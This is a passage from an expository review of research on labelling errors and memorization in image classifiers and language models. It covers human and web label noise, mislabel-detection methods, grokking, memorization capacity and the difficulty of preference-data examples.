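Some findings hold for real labelling errors. Networks can fit both real and random errors, and examples with either kind tend to rank as difficult. But real errors often follow patterns that a network can learn from other examples, so a network that reproduces a real error may have memorized the label or learned to make the same mistake as the annotators.

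### How real errors differ from random corruption

Random corruption assigns labels without regard to the image. If it labels a photograph of a cat "truck", the memorization score is close to 1, because networks almost never predict "truck" for that photograph unless they trained on it with that label.

A person who mislabels a cat is more likely to call it "dog" than "truck", and is more likely to make the mistake when the photograph is blurred or shows only part of the animal. A network can learn to make the same mistake from other photographs, because real dogs look similar and annotators may have labelled other cats "dog" too. If 40% of networks answer "dog" without having trained on the photograph, and all of them do after training on it, the memorization score is only 0.6, the difference between the two rates. If nearly all networks would predict the wrong label anyway, the score is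 near zero.

Human errors are also spread over fewer wrong labels than random errors are. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong in each of ten classes. If the errors are spread evenly, 60% of cats keep the label "cat" and each wrong label appears on about 4.4% of them, so "cat" is 13.5 times as common as any wrong label. If all the errors go to one class, "dog" appears on 40% of cats, and "cat" is only 1.5 times as common. Among the cats that look most like dogs, "dog" could be the more common label, and a network would then learn the wrong answer first.

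Corruption rates of 20% to 80% are far above the error rates of carefully built datasets. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels with later human judgements and found errors in 11.1% of ImageNet's validation images and 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test images. Error rates in automatically collected datasets are closer to the experimental range. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, cite estimates of 20% for the food photographs in Food-101N and 38% for the clothing photographs in Clothing1M.

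### Errors by human annotators

Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. Their CIFAR-10N dataset has three workers' labels for each image, and CIFAR-100N has one. With only one worker's label per image, about 18% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues also made a set with 40% wrong labels by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one.

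Workers mostly confused similar classes. They often confused trucks with automobiles, and they swapped about 20% of the snakes and worms in CIFAR-100. For "streetcar", "shrew" and "pine tree", one wrong label was more common than the right one, so the true label lacked the lead that lets networks recover it under random corruption. Some "errors" were defensible, because workers tended to choose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

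To isolate the effect of which images people mislabel, Wei and colleagues made a matched set of random errors. They relabelled trucks as automobiles at the same rate as the workers had, but chose the trucks at random. They also divided each class into five clusters of similar images and confirmed that the human errors differed from random ones, because the workers' confusion rates varied between clusters far more than chance would explain.

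They then trained a ResNet-34 on both kinds of error. With the original labels, it reached 92.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, matched random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label where available | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
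| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors did considerably more harm than random errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. The difference nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, possibly because confusion rates between a hundred narrow classes capture more of the pattern in the errors.

The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted the human errors more readily than the matched ones. Wei and colleagues measured this by counting an image as memorized once the network gave any class a probability above 95%. Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. However, high confidence alone does not show memorization in Feldman's sense.

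The extra harm also depends on the training method. Early-learning regularization, which keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, gave slightly better CIFAR-10 accuracy with human errors than with matched random ones. The method relies on early predictions being mostly right, so this result suggests that networks still make mostly correct predictions early in training when the errors are human.

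### Errors from web searches

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite for images from the web, where real errors did less harm than random ones. They collected images from Google, mostly by searching for the class names from two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people checked whether each of 212,588 images matched its label.

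The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the original training images with web images that had wrong labels. For comparison, they randomly mislabelled the same shares of the original images. The next table shows the results of ordinary training with 40% of the labels wrong. Each cell gives the best test accuracy during training, then the accuracy at the end.

| Dataset and starting point | Random errors | Web errors |
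|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random starting weights | 56.9%, 43.5% | 64.5%, 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, network already trained on ImageNet | 81.6%, 61.0% | 80.7%, 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, random starting weights | 40.4%, 37.2% | 77.4%, 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, network already trained on ImageNet | 69.3%, 56.8% | 82.2%, 81.4% |

Final accuracy was higher with web errors in every row. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the wrong images still resemble the right ones. A search for "ladybug", for example, also returned flies and other bugs.

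They also note that accuracy fell less from its peak with web errors, and infer that networks may not learn general patterns first in this case. But the fall measures how much late training harms accuracy, not the order in which a network fits correct and wrong labels. With random errors and random starting weights, accuracy on Stanford Cars fell by only 3 points, although even its peak was poor. On Mini-ImageNet, accuracy still fell by 7 to 10 points with web errors. The results show that early stopping helps less with web errors, especially for cars, but don't establish what the networks learn first.

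The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Jiang and colleagues' random errors spread evenly over all classes, while those of Wei and colleagues already fall on similar classes. The mislabelled images also differ in whether their true class is in the test set. CIFAR-10's test set includes cats, so learning to call a cat a dog directly causes test errors. Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so a network that learns to call flies ladybugs loses little test accuracy.

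Methods designed for random errors also helped less with web errors. At a label-error rate of 50% on Mini-ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues' own training method raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points with random errors and by 2.4 with web errors.

### Using corrupted examples to find real errors

If corrupted examples resemble real errors, a researcher can plant some in a dataset and look for other examples that behave like them. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to clean datasets.

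The method uses an example's margin, which is the network's raw score for the training label minus its highest raw score for any other class. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" score, so its margin is negative for most of training. Pleiss and colleagues average the margin over epochs because it varies too much at any one epoch to separate correct labels from wrong ones.

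They set the cut-off as follows.

1. Add a class that does not exist. For CIFAR-100, this is class 101.
2. Move randomly chosen images into it until it has about as many as an average class. For a training set of 45,000 images and 100 real classes, that is about 446 images.
3. Train the network until the first scheduled reduction in the learning rate, before it has memorized most of the difficult labels.
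4. Find the average margin that 99% of the planted images fall below.
5. Flag every other image at or below that value. Then repeat the procedure with new planted images, so that the first set is also checked.

The label of a planted image is always wrong. If the researchers drew random labels from the real classes instead, they might correct an image that was already mislabelled.

Pleiss and colleagues took six datasets with no added corruption, removed the flagged images, and retrained. The first two datasets in the table come from web searches.

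| Dataset | Images removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-100, removing random images instead always increased the error, so the flagged images were harmful on balance. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, by contrast, removing highly memorized CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy. A very negative margin identifies contradicted labels, while a high memorization score also covers rare but valid images. The improvement from removing the flagged images does not prove that all of them were mislabelled, and some were probably just ambiguous.

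The method works poorly when errors follow a strict pattern. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by changing 40% of CIFAR-10 labels, always to the next class in a fixed order. Cleaning reduced test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas with 40% random errors it reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%.

Pleiss and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which 40% of birds are labelled "dog". For any bird, the network learns to predict "bird" with roughly 60% confidence and "dog" with 40%, so a bird labelled "dog" has only a slightly negative margin. The labels on the planted images follow no such pattern, and their margins are much lower. The cut-off is therefore too low to catch most of the errors. They doubt that such extreme patterns are common in practice, and the method still worked well when only 20% of the labels were wrong.

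### How many hard clean images does cleaning discard?

A cleaning method can find nearly all the wrong labels and still discard many more correct ones. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores images on three signs of a wrong label: disagreement with the labels of similar images, distance from the centre of an image cluster, and difficulty during training. The method divides the images into two, three or four groups and keeps the cleanest. In the corrupted CIFAR-10 data, 90% of the affected images had random labels and the rest were visual outliers.

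| Corruption rate | Number of groups | Corrupted images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 98.4% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 3 | 99.8% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4 | 99.8% | 32.8% |
| 40% | 2 | 90.6% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 3 | 98.0% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 4 | 98.8% | 19.8% |

At a corruption rate of 5%, even the two-group version removed about 4,900 clean images along with fewer than 2,500 corrupted ones. Most of the difference between versions came from how many images they removed. When Chen and colleagues made all three versions remove the same number of images at this corruption rate, about a third of the images each one removed were corrupted.

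Chen and colleagues then counted how many of the wrongly removed clean images were hard, meaning among the most difficult 20% of images with the same training label. At a corruption rate of 5%, hard images made up 53.3% of the wrong removals. If this figure refers to the three-group version, the method discarded about 7,500 hard clean images. The hardest 20% of the dataset is 10,000 images, and up to 2,500 of those were corrupted, so the method would have discarded nearly every hard clean image.

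The share was 73.8% at a corruption rate of 10%, 12.0% at 20% and 0.12% at 40%. At 40%, corrupted images alone can fill the hardest 20% of every class, so almost no clean image can count as hard. The decline is therefore not evidence that hard clean images are safer in a heavily corrupted dataset. The 5% result also depends on the cut-off for "hard", ranging from 18.2% to 81.3% as the cut-off moves from the top 10% to the top 30%. Some of the overlap also follows from the method's design, because it uses difficulty to help choose which images to remove. Still, the experiment shows that at low corruption rates, a method can mistake many hard clean images for corrupted ones.

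### Are the hardest benchmark images mislabelled?

Guo asked how many of the images that networks get wrong are mislabelled. Designers of difficult benchmarks often keep only the images on which current models fail, but a correct answer also counts as a failure if the label is wrong.

Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for which a later project had people mark every object they noticed. All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of the 1,833 for which the annotators reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind of error a benchmark designer would want, where the image was correctly labelled and showed a single object that no classifier recognized.

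The result was similar on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, where 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled. Human checking may prevent the problem. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear images of single objects from those a model had misclassified. One person's blind check found wrong labels on about 10% of the images whose correct label could be decided, which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole.

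These results affect the comparison between corrupted and hard clean examples, because many of the hardest images in an ordinary dataset may be mislabelled. If a study doesn't check their labels, their resemblance to corrupted examples is weak evidence about correctly labelled images. Zielinski and colleagues applied a much milder test when they ranked ImageNet's training images with eight networks, so the share of errors in their hardest group was probably lower than 61%.

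The 61% figure covers only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Those images include about a fifth of the wrong labels in the validation set, so the figure does not mean that most wrong labels look like random ones. The median classifier predicted 47% of the wrong labels, although it had never trained on the mislabelled images. A random wrong label among a thousand classes would match a prediction far less than 1% of the time.

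If these images had been in the training set, their average memorization score could therefore not have been much above 0.53, whereas corrupted examples score close to 1. The exact figure is uncertain because two human relabelling projects disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. The result is still direct evidence that networks can learn many real labelling errors from other examples.

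### Do detection methods work on realistic errors?

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, compared detection methods on 19 datasets of text and tables. Each dataset had two kinds of error. For the first, the researchers gave 30% of the examples a random label. The second came from simple labelling rules, such as one that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. Such rules make mistakes wherever the wording is misleading, so their mistakes follow patterns in the text.

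The researchers removed the examples that each method scored as least trustworthy, trained a new model on the rest and measured its loss on test data. Filtering usually worked less well on rule-based errors than on random ones. A method's results on the two kinds of error also had no clear correlation, so success on random errors was a poor guide to which method to use.

The two kinds of error differed in number as well as in pattern. Fifteen of the datasets have two classes, so redrawing 30% of their labels at random makes only 15% wrong. The rules got more than 15% wrong in ten of these fifteen. George and colleagues scaled each result between no filtering and perfect filtering, which corrects for some of this difference but perhaps not all. They also used linear models and decision trees instead of deep networks, so their results are more about the detection methods than about how deep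 networks memorize.

Filtering also depended on having some reliable labels. When George and colleagues used a validation set with the same kind of errors to choose how many examples to remove, removing none usually appeared best. The model had learned the rules' mistakes, and repeating them raised its validation score.

The methods also removed too many examples from small classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the models' confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Uncalibrated models tend to have too little confidence in rare classes, and detectors treat low confidence as a sign of a wrong label. In a collection of text messages, the five with the lowest trust scores from one detector were all labelled "spam", the smaller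 class, and three of those labels were correct.

Chibane and colleagues corrected the confidence levels with a separate set of examples before looking for errors. On the same 19 datasets with rule-based errors, this stopped the detectors from favouring large classes and significantly reduced the final test loss for all four methods they tried. A few dozen correctly labelled examples were enough to help, but there was no clear improvement when these examples also contained labelling errors. The correction applies to whole classes, so it may not protect a rare kind of image within a large class, such as a barred "7".

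### Which results carry over?

The capacity results carry over most easily to real labelling errors, because a network that can fit arbitrary labels can also fit labels with a pattern. The finding that training has two phases carries over only in part. A network can recover the true class early in training only where the correct label is more common among similar images than any single wrong label. This holds for most random corruption but can fail for ambiguous images and easily confused classes.

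Measures of difficulty remain useful for finding errors that the rest of the data contradicts, but they miss many errors that the other data supports. This fits the weak overall result of Bathula and Joshi's gradient measure on human labels. Second-split forgetting should have the same weakness, since training on new data with the same mistakes would reinforce a wrong label instead of making the model forget it.

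Fitting a wrong random label shows that a network has memorized it, because the label can't be predicted from other examples. Many real labelling errors can be predicted this way, so a network may fit them without memorizing them. To test whether it has memorized such an error, researchers need Feldman's comparison between networks trained with and without the example.

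## Do the findings hold for language models?

Some of the findings hold for language models. In one study, small language models trained on data with a few wrong answers gave the right answers first and the wrong ones later, as image classifiers do. In a separate arithmetic experiment, however, a network fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. In ordinary text, it is often unclear what would count as a corrupted label.

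### What counts as a label in text?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The next token is therefore the label. After "The capital of France is", the label is "Paris".

Random-label corruption relies on each input having one right label, but most text can continue in many ways. The words "door", "letter" and "window" can all follow "She opened the", so replacing one with another doesn't make the label wrong.

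Reproducing training data is also weaker evidence of memorization in a language model than in a classifier trained on random labels. A classifier that gives an image its random label must have stored that label, whereas a language model may be able to work out a passage from its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the value of 2¹⁰⁰. If the model produces all 31 digits, it may have memorized them or calculated them.

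Researchers avoid these problems by using questions with one right answer, strings of random tokens, or pairs of responses labelled with the one people prefer.

### Right answers first

*Reason to Rote* trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. The training set contained 40,000 sums, and 5% of them had a random answer that differed from the correct one in every digit.

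By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers in training. Each step used 2,048 sums, so by then the model had been trained on each wrong answer about 200 times without memorizing it. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

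These scores cover only the first digit of each answer, but that digit largely determined the rest. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a corrupted sum, the model usually completed the answer correctly.

A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text included the facts that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the model could combine them to answer "Helen". Here too, the model first gave correct answers to the corrupted questions, although its accuracy on them never reached 100%.

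The model often reached the correct first digit before switching to the memorized wrong one, rather than simply looking up the wrong answer. The researchers applied its final output step to earlier layers to see what each layer would predict. One layer before the end, the prediction was the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the prediction was correct for close to 0% and the memorized wrong digit for close to 100%.

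Memorized answers also depended partly on the intermediate steps of the reasoning. In the question task, the researchers erased the information about the linking person, such as Drew, from the model's internal activity. This made the model less likely to give the memorized answer, although a table that matched questions to wrong answers would not need that information. The erasure reduced correct answers to new questions even more.

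In the addition task, the researchers traced the change to individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. The neuron's response to this problem fell from 2.07 early in training to 0.18 at the end, while its overall response pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the early activity of whole layers of such neurons removed much of the memorization and left accuracy on unseen problems at 100%.

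*Reason to Rote* calls these small exceptions "outlier heuristics". The toy regression stored its corrupted example in a similar way, with a private weight large enough to cancel the common one.

These models were small and started from random weights. A larger model with about 500 million parameters, also trained from scratch on the addition task, showed the same change from right to wrong answers across its layers. A model that had already learned addition from other text might behave differently.

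### Wrong answers first

Liu and Lu used addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network had one hidden layer and was not a language model.

The model fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first epochs, under several optimizers. Larger networks soon fitted all the labels. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only much later, a delay known as grokking.

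Liu and Lu attribute this early lead to using the whole training set at every step, but the addition table may also contribute. No other correctly labelled pair that starts with 5 or ends with 9 has the same answer as 5 + 9. But if the label of 5 + 9 is changed to 60, the correct pairs 5 + 55 and 51 + 9 both have that label, and each has an even chance of being in the training set. A network that has learned only which answers go with each number would therefore favour the wrong label. At higher corruption rates, wrong labels on other pairs would support correct answers in the same way, which fits the smaller lead that Liu and Lu found at those rates.

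Liu and Lu also report an early lead for wrong labels on MNIST, but chance can explain it. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one step. If it had ignored the training labels and spread the other 97.1% of its predictions evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would have matched 97.1/9, or 10.8%, of the wrong labels. After the second step it matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, close to the 6.0% that the same calculation predicts. The MNIST network was briefly worse than chance at recognizing digits, which is different from fitting wrong labels quickly. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result in the same way, because that network went on to fit the wrong labels.

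Even when most labels were wrong, the arithmetic network learned the rule internally. Each neuron's weights, plotted against the numbers from 0 to 112, formed a regular wave with irregular additions. Keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron gave nearly perfect test accuracy in networks trained with 80% of the labels wrong. In a transformer trained on modular addition, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Both studies found a general rule alongside the memorized errors, but they differ on which the networks learned first.

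### Why does the order differ?

The two addition experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | *Reason to Rote* | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary addition, written in digits | Addition modulo 113, with each number a separate symbol |
| Model | Transformer with four layers | Network with one hidden layer |
| Training examples | 40,000 of 16 million (0.25%) | About 6,400 of 12,769 (50%) |
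| Examples per step | 2,048 | All |
| Main optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.0001 | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 |
| Fitted first | Correct answers | Wrong answers, by a small margin |

The type of optimizer is unlikely to be the cause, since both experiments mainly used AdamW, but the learning rate and the number of examples per step could matter. The share of possible examples seen in training does not explain the order by itself. The network that saw half of all pairs generalized late, even though seeing half might be expected to make a rule easier to find than seeing 0.25%.

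The tasks also offer different shortcuts. In ordinary addition, the leading digits of the two numbers give the first digit of the answer about half the time, so even a crude pattern favours correct answers. In modular addition with separate symbols, neither number alone gives any clue to the answer.

On a single task, a model's size can determine whether it memorizes or generalizes faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of different widths on modular division. For each size, they counted the epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs and the epochs needed to fit the same number of random labels. Generalization took fewer epochs than memorization in the small models but more in the large ones.

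The model size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across ten versions of the task. However, grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

Memorization time depended mainly on *f*, the information in the random labels divided by the model's estimated capacity:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1*f*).

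By this formula, labels that would fill 10% of a model's capacity took about 37 epochs, and labels that would fill 50% took about 3,100. The formula is a fit to these experiments, and Song and Ye found that predictions of where grokking begins need recalibrating for each training setup. They never mixed wrong labels with correct ones. Their results help explain why a model may memorize before it generalizes, but not why it would fit wrong labels faster than correct ones.

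The speed at which a model fits an example therefore measures difficulty only when the model finds shared patterns before it memorizes. In Liu and Lu's experiment, learning time would rank corrupted examples as slightly easier than uncorrupted ones. The network fitted the correct labels before it could apply the rule to unseen pairs, so how fast it fitted them is little evidence of how well the rule supports those labels.

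Feldman's memorization score also depends on when researchers measure it. On a clean modular addition dataset, a network can fit the training set before it generalizes. If networks trained without a particular pair can only guess at that stage, they are right about 1% of the time, and the pair's score is about 0.99. Once such networks have learned the rule, the score falls towards zero, although the pair and the dataset are unchanged. Researchers who want to rank examples by learning speed should first check that accuracy on unseen data rises before the model has fitted its whole training set.

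### How much can a language model memorize?

Morris and colleagues separate memorization from generalization by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which represents what a model could predict from general knowledge of the data. For a text *x*, what they call unintended memorization is approximately

log₂(*p*(*x*) / *r*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives the text and *r*(*x*) is the probability from the reference model. A negative result counts as zero. If the reference model can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, it also gives the digits a high probability, and the trained model gets little credit for memorizing them. Like Feldman's score, the measure subtracts what a model could have predicted without storing the example.

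Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalize. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the number of strings grew, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

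Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average amount of data stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data. Song and Ye adapted the method to random labels and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models learned one random answer per example instead of a whole string, and their architecture and training also differed. Both figures are lower bounds, not universal constants, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

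On real text, models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and then relied more on patterns shared across passages. Morris and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether they completed it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. With large datasets, the success rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on unseen passages, so generalization could account for the remaining successes.

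That result describes average passages in a dataset without duplicates, but a model can still memorize particular texts. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the language model Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole first Harry Potter book when given its opening words. A popular book probably appears many times in training data collected from the web.

### Which abilities depend on the same weights as recited text?

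Merullo and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, applied their weight-editing method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. As with their image classifier, they removed directions in the weights along which the average loss has little curvature.

The model recited 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On historical quotations not used to develop the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its other abilities declined to very different degrees.

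| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed for countries' largest cities, a common kind of fact, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. Rare facts resemble atypical images, so the result suggests that some hard but correct knowledge depends on the same kind of weight directions as recited text.

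Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized common sums, or it may calculate them with directions that few other tasks use. Low average curvature shows that a direction is narrowly used, but does not show that it stores memorized examples.

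Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic and factual questions activated the removed directions more strongly, relative to the ones they kept, than ordinary text did. Questions about a supplied text relied on the removed directions much less than recited passages did. This pattern matches the damage from the edit, which is evidence against the possibility that precise skills are simply the first to fail after any damage to the weights. It does not prove that removing these directions caused all of the damage. Goodfire also acknowledges that the edit can remove too much and can miss some memorized passages.

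### Are hard preference examples mislabelled?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on preference data. Each example has a question and two responses, and the label records which response is better. Corrupting such a label means swapping the two responses.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked these examples by difficulty. They trained models on half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and averaged the results over three random splits. The examples with a high loss were also the ones models learned late. The researchers then compared training on all the data with training on the easiest half. The table shows how often a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

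| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| All examples, with suspected wrong labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Easiest half | 28.9% | 25.3% |

Training on the easiest half also encouraged longer answers, which can influence judges, but most of the gain remained after a correction for length.

If the hard examples hurt performance because their labels were wrong, flipping the labels should help. Gao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a smaller dataset in order of difficulty, with the labels of the hardest 40% flipped. Performance still dropped when training reached those examples.

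This shows that wrong labels are probably not the main problem, but they could still be common. Flipping every label in a group corrects the wrong ones and corrupts the right ones, so it improves the group only if more than half were wrong. The second row of the table reports a more selective test, in which a separate model chose which labels to flip. Those flips brought only small gains, although that model could also have made mistakes.

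Larger models could use more of the hard examples. The share of the training data that gave the best results rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest examples are too difficult for a model of a given size to learn. Wrong labels alone would not explain this trend, since a larger model has no obvious reason to benefit from them.

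Removing hard examples also lowered Mistral 7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 30.4% after training on all the preference data, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60% and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which are often hard, and partly to correct answers that the model wrote in the wrong format.
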